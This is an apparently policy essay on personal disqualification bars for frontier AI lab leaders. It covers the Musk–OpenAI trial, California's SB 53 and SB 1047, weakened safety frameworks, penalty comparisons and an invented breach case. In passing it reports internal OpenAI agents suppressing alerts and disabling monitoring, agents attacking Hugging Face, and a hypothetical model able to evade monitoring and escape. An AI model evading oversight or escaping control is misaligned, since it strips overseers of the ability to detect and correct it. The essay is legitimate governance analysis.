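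The trial began in late April 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury returned while she was hearing arguments about remedies, so she never ruled on whether she could or should remove the two executives. Musk said he would appeal and dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on an appeal is publicly known as of early December.

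The court left open a question that is relevant to safety commitments. According to Fortune (2026), the jurors and judge would have had to decide whether the founders' messages to Musk when they were setting up OpenAI had created a formal, legally enforceable charitable trust. Labs' safety promises raise a similar problem, because a company can make them publicly and repeatedly without accepting a legal duty to anyone. If a court had held that informal assurances about OpenAI's mission were binding, other people who had given money to a lab because of its promises might have tried the same argument.

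A regulator would have had more time to bring a case than Musk did, since the SEC has ten years to ask for a bar and British ministers have no deadline in public-interest cases. Musk was also asking only for Altman and Brockman to leave OpenAI. If he had won, they could have started another lab immediately, and many of their colleagues, who had threatened to follow them in 2023, might have joined them.

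Musk's position shows the risk of letting private parties seek a leader's removal. He controls xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and Altman alleged that the lawsuit was meant to help that business, according to the news agency UNB. A competitor may have the money and knowledge to bring a case that a regulator would miss. But it also gains if the other lab loses its leader, even if the leader has done nothing wrong. British law largely avoids this problem by reserving most disqualification applications for public authorities. In the United States, only the SEC can ask for an officer-and-director bar.

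## Would a bar work on the leaders of frontier labs?

A bar can deter the head of a lab only if a regulator can prove that the lab broke a safety commitment and trace the decision to that person. The leader must also value the position more than whatever they would gain from the breach. Removing a leader prevents harm only if that person loses real control and the successor is more careful. Even then, a bar could do more harm than good if it discouraged people from reporting problems, drove careful leaders out of the industry or let officials use it against their critics.

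### Proving a breach

In September 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), in May OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, promising to assess every new model for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, and to assign a risk tier for each. Between June and September it released three models, the last of them GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them.

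OpenAI replied that it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the framework has no category for loss of control.

Anyone can check whether a published report contains a risk tier, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff assigned one privately, and a lawyer might argue that the framework required only a private assignment. In February, OpenAI had already said that the Midas Project misread the Preparedness Framework, while conceding that the text was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. A lab that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them ambiguously, because a court is unlikely to disqualify someone over a sentence with two reasonable meanings.

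Labs can also change their own rules. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. When developers published an account of their revisions, they omitted or only vaguely described 64% of the material changes, and they left weakenings unannounced more often than improvements. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it had deleted the example illustrating one danger threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

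Language models did much of the coding for Zhu's study, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when two other models recoded a sample, the results showed nearly as much weakening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also reports commitments that labs weakened without a clear explanation, but cautions that a lab may simplify its public document while improving what it does internally.

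Labs made these changes while they faced small fines or none. For example, Anthropic's best-known promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version released in February 2026 dropped that promise but kept the existing safeguards and added regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). A personal bar would give the people who approve a framework a much stronger reason to delete any commitment that could put them at risk.

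Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and noted that the promise had always been conditional because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them. If breaking the promise could have barred Dario Amodei from running the company, Anthropic would probably have dropped it sooner or never made it.

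A lab cannot repeal a duty fixed by law, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that a lab could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that prohibited releases posing unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the amended law has no such rule. The rule would have been a poor basis for a bar anyway, since experts disagree about which risks are reasonable.

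A better model is the June 2024 draft of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It required developers to write safety protocols specific enough that an outsider could readily tell whether the developer had followed them. A statute could apply the same standard to a short list of compulsory tests and let a regulator update the list as models change. A bar for skipping a test would then rest on a clear breach, and labs could still promise more than the required tests without exposing their leaders to a bar.

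### Tracing the breach to a person

The SB 1047 draft also tied a lab's compliance to a person unusually directly. It would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the lab had complied. The certificate would have had to describe the model's dangerous capabilities and test results, and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail even if staff followed it. An officer who signed would have found it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the danger. Legislators removed the perjury penalty that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill and later signed the narrower SB 53, as Pho recounts. SB 53 does not require an officer's signature.

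Certification records who took responsibility for a financial report, but a prosecutor still has to prove what that person knew. Chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002. In 2005, in the first criminal trial of a chief executive under that rule, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, although five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. An executive can still be barred after an acquittal. In 2007, Scrushy accepted an officer-and-director bar when he settled the SEC's civil case.

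A yearly certificate would come too late for labs that release several models a year. OpenAI released all three models in the Midas Project's complaint within about three months. If an officer had to sign a certificate before each release, the officer would have to decide whether to sign while the lab could still change its release plans.

Without certificates, a government has to reconstruct who decided what. Florida alleges in its complaint that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's safety policies and personally chose which features went into production. The state still has to prove this. California has so far named no executive in its own suit.

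Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter less as AI advances. Petrin would treat managers as stewards, who are responsible more for having sound controls in place than for individual decisions. This view is compatible with barring leaders who run a lab without the required tests, because arranging those tests is a steward's job.

Lost records are a more immediate problem. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes AI systems that modify their own code or training. Unless the company keeps logs that nobody can alter, each round of changes can overwrite the evidence linking the system's behavior to a decision and the person who made it. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

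Shareholders can already sue officers in Delaware for ignoring warnings in their own areas of responsibility, but they must allege specific facts that show bad faith, which is difficult without records. A disqualification law would need to require secure logs and make a named officer responsible for them, so that missing records would count against that officer instead of protecting everyone.

### The office and the gain

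According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI's value rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in less than four years. At $850 billion, a release that adds 1% to the company's value is worth $8.5 billion to its owners. But many lab leaders are already so rich that more money may matter less to them than control over a technology they consider historic. If a leader thinks a bar is likely, the threat of losing that control probably outweighs the gain from an ordinary shortcut, such as releasing a model two weeks before a test is finished.

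Rivalry makes the gain larger. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested no company can slow down alone without regulation. A bar that applied to every lab in a country would help, because each leader would know that the others risked their jobs by skipping the same test. It would do nothing about labs elsewhere, and a leader who feared a Chinese lab would pull ahead could justify almost any shortcut.

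The threat of a bar is weakest against a leader who believes that their lab is safer than its rivals and that one release will give it a decisive advantage. A bar imposed a year later would remove the chief executive but leave the lab's advantage intact, so suspending the model would hurt the executive more. Skipping a test before such a release could also be especially dangerous.

### What a barred founder keeps

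A founder barred under existing British or SEC rules keeps their shares and votes. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, could therefore still choose its directors if he were barred. An AI bar would need to suspend the founder's votes, as American bank prohibitions do. Forcing the founder to sell the shares as well would not solve the problem, because the founder could spend the proceeds on a new lab.

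Informal influence is harder to remove, but an AI law could follow British disqualification law and penalize managers who knowingly take instructions from a barred person.

A barred founder would need money, staff and computing power to start a new lab. Altman had offers of all three within days of his dismissal in 2023. Money and staff can cross borders easily, but a government can monitor large purchases of computing power. The SB 1047 draft would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a frontier model, ask about the customer's business purpose and keep records for seven years. A regulator could use similar checks to find a barred founder's new company. The founder could avoid them by building a data center or renting from a provider in a country that does not cooperate, but either would take time.

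A well-designed bar would thus end most of a founder's control over the old lab and delay their control of a new one. In a field that changes this quickly, a delay of two or three years could matter a lot.

### Whether the successor would be safer

Zhu's figures suggest that no single, unusually careless leader is responsible for the weakening of safety frameworks. The share of weakened commitments is 75% overall and stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. The results also vary under the same leader. Google DeepMind weakened 17 of the 24 existing commitments it changed in one revision and 6 of 16 in the next, with Demis Hassabis in charge both times. A barred leader's successor would face the same pressures.

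The wording of a framework is an imperfect measure of conduct, though, and lying about a test is different from softening a document. Replacing a leader who lied probably helps. After other breaches, a regulator could make a better successor more likely by requiring its approval for the appointment, as British regulators do for senior bankers.

### Bad news and careful leaders

Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company saw this as an incentive not to make the declaration. A bar for bad test results would give whoever ran the tests the same incentive not to report danger. The trigger should therefore be skipping a test or lying about it, never the test's result.

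Incident reports need protection too, because executives who feared for their own jobs would have more reason to hold information back. Even without the threat of a bar, OpenAI gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. OpenAI says it has been transparent and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

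One answer is to forgive people who report quickly. Under the SB 1047 draft, a developer that wrongly exempted a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days after training and stopped operating the model until it met the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration has a broader policy, under which it generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licenses for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days to a system that NASA runs.

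A regulator would also depend on insiders to reveal what their bosses hide. SB 53 protects some of them, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. The SB 1047 draft expressly covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on dangerous capabilities. A law that relied on disqualification would need to cover at least as many people.

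Nobody has asked careful people whether they would refuse to run labs under such a bar, so any answer is a guess. A bar for breaking the lab's own promises would be the worst design for careful people, because it would expose the leaders who promised most. A bar tied to compulsory tests that are the same for every lab avoids this.

### Use against political opponents

In 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, in a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use of its models. Judge Rita Lin struck down the label on 27 August. She agreed with Anthropic that it was retaliation for protected speech (Guariglia, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, 2026) and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*,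 2026).

The Pentagon can still stop buying from Anthropic. But the ruling bars the government from ordering other agencies to cut ties with the company or preventing military contractors from doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

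An administration that will do this to a company might well use a bar against its chief executive. Anthropic won a case in which the judge found the government's stated reason baseless. A case based on a real breach would be harder to defeat, and an official who wanted to remove an outspoken leader could look for one and ignore the same breach at other labs. OpenAI has already complained that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. If every lab has similar failures, whoever brings the cases can choose which leader to remove.

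The state cases against OpenAI are more reassuring, because attorneys general from both parties have pursued the company, Republicans in Florida and Alabama and a Democrat in California. The opposite danger is favoritism, as the SEC's lenient settlement with Musk in 2026 suggests. Independent judges, who can reject a vindictive case, have no power to make an official bring a case against a friend.

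### Compared with other penalties

| Penalty | Certainty | Speed | Reversibility | Fit to catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bar | Low to moderate, because someone must prove personal fault | Months to years | A court can lift it, but cannot return the lost years | May prevent the next breach |
| Larger company fine | Moderate, with no need to identify a person | Months to years | High | Weak if the harm exceeds the lab's value |
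| Fine tied to pay | Similar to a bar | Faster if the lab has held back the pay | High | Weak against a leader who does not care about money |
| Suspension until compliance | High for a missing test | Days to weeks | High, apart from lost sales | Strong if it comes before the harm |
| License conditions | High, because the lab must show compliance first | Before release | High, apart from delay | Strong if the regulator can judge the tests |
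| Prison | Low | Years | None for time served | Comes too late, except as a threat |

The SB 1047 draft tied the maximum company fine to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, a lab would face a fine of up to $100 million and then $300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Fines this large might deter an ordinary shortcut, and the state would not have to prove which executive took it.

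Salary is a poor basis for a personal fine at these companies. Mark Zuckerberg's base salary at Meta, for example, is $1 a year. A regulator would have to count gains on shares, or make labs withhold part of their executives' shares for several years and cancel the withheld shares after a breach.

A regulator can suspend a model quickly because it has to show only that the test is missing, not who is to blame. The power to suspend would need to cover internal use, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not released. SB 53 does not grant this power. ARI notes that the law does not even require a lab to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a deployed model. The SB 1047 draft would have allowed injunctions, but only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

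Ordinary lawsuits are much slower. California sued OpenAI about four months after the July attack, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

License conditions could stop a dangerous release before it happened, while the other penalties in the table could only deter one. They would require a regulator with enough expertise to judge the tests, and they would slow down safe models along with dangerous ones. They would also carry a political risk, because an official could delay a critic's model without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Prosecutors would probably reserve prison for lies and concealment, because the criminal standard of proof is high.

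A bar works better than the alternatives in the narrower case where a leader is likely to break the rules again and the company can afford any fine.

### A defensible design

The most defensible bar would apply to a few clear duties and leave everything else to company penalties.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Using or releasing a frontier model without a compulsory test, signing a false safety certificate, or destroying or withholding required records |
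| Standard of fault | The person knew of the breach or ignored a specific warning |
| Decision-maker | A judge, on an application from an independent safety regulator |
| Scope | No managing, advising on releases or voting shares at any frontier lab, listed or private |
| Length | Two to ten years, or life for a second deliberate breach |
| Appeal | To a higher court, with the full bar on hold until it rules |
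| Early reporting | No bar for an accidental breach reported within ten days, and a shorter one for a deliberate breach |

The fault standard resembles the one for American bankers. It excludes ordinary carelessness, to avoid making leaders too cautious, but covers leaders who ignore warnings from the safety team.

Suspending the bar during an appeal protects leaders against a vindictive case, but it would also let a guilty leader keep releasing models. The judge should therefore be able to stop the leader from approving releases for up to 90 days at a time if there is evidence of a continuing danger. Ministers, the White House and rival labs should have no power to start a case. The regulator should publish its reasons when it drops a case, so that outsiders can see whether it treats similar labs alike.

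The bar should still allow a person to do research under someone else's direction. A complete ban on AI work would add little safety and give the person more reason to move abroad.

### An invented breach

Suppose the law bars labs from giving a new frontier model internet access until an outside evaluator has tested whether it can evade monitoring. The evaluator tells a lab's chief executive that the test needs three more weeks. A rival is about to announce a similar model. The chief executive signs a certificate stating that the test is complete and lets 300 engineers start using the model.

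The head of testing, who had objected in writing, tells the regulator on 8 March. The next day, the regulator orders the lab to disconnect the model. This order requires proof only that the test is unfinished. On 20 March, a judge reads the written objection and bars the chief executive from approving releases for 90 days, then renews the bar in June.

At the hearing in July, the chief executive argues that the early results looked good and that nobody was hurt. Neither point is a defense to signing a false certificate. The judge imposes a five-year bar, a higher court upholds it in November, and the regulator approves a successor. If the evaluator had sent the chief executive a forged report showing that the test was complete, there would have been no knowing breach and no bar. If the chief executive had reported the false certificate on 3 March and disconnected the model, the bar might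 have been two years.

Suppose the model had escaped on 2 March. The regulator did not yet know about the breach, and this procedure would not have stopped the escape. Only the threat of a bar could have helped, by changing the chief executive's mind the day before.

### The case for having no bar

In the hypothetical breach, the law on compulsory tests defined the offense, the certificate and the written objection proved it, and the suspension contained the model. A country with all these rules can already stop most untested models, so a bar would add only some deterrence. Without them, a country could seldom prove enough to bar anyone. In either case, legislators might do better to focus on testing and inspection.

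Legislators may not be able to get both a bar and well-enforced safety duties. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. Whatever the motive, a large lab's support makes new duties easier to pass, and a proposal to remove its leaders could end that support. A bar also sounds severe and costs almost nothing to enact, so a legislature could adopt one without funding the inspectors.

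Punishing directors after the harm is done can be acceptable in company law because most business failures do limited damage, and courts handle enough of them for the punishments to deter other directors. Frontier AI has only a few dozen leaders and might produce one catastrophe rather than many smaller failures. If an untested model helped someone start a pandemic, barring the person who released it would protect nobody from that pandemic. Before any such catastrophe, an administration could use the power to disqualify lab leaders it disliked.

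Supporters can reply that inspectors depend on what labs tell them, and that a leader who has deceived them once can do it again until removed. This is a good argument for barring people who lie to inspectors or destroy records, but a much weaker one for barring a leader who openly misses a test, because a regulator can see that the test is missing and suspend the model.
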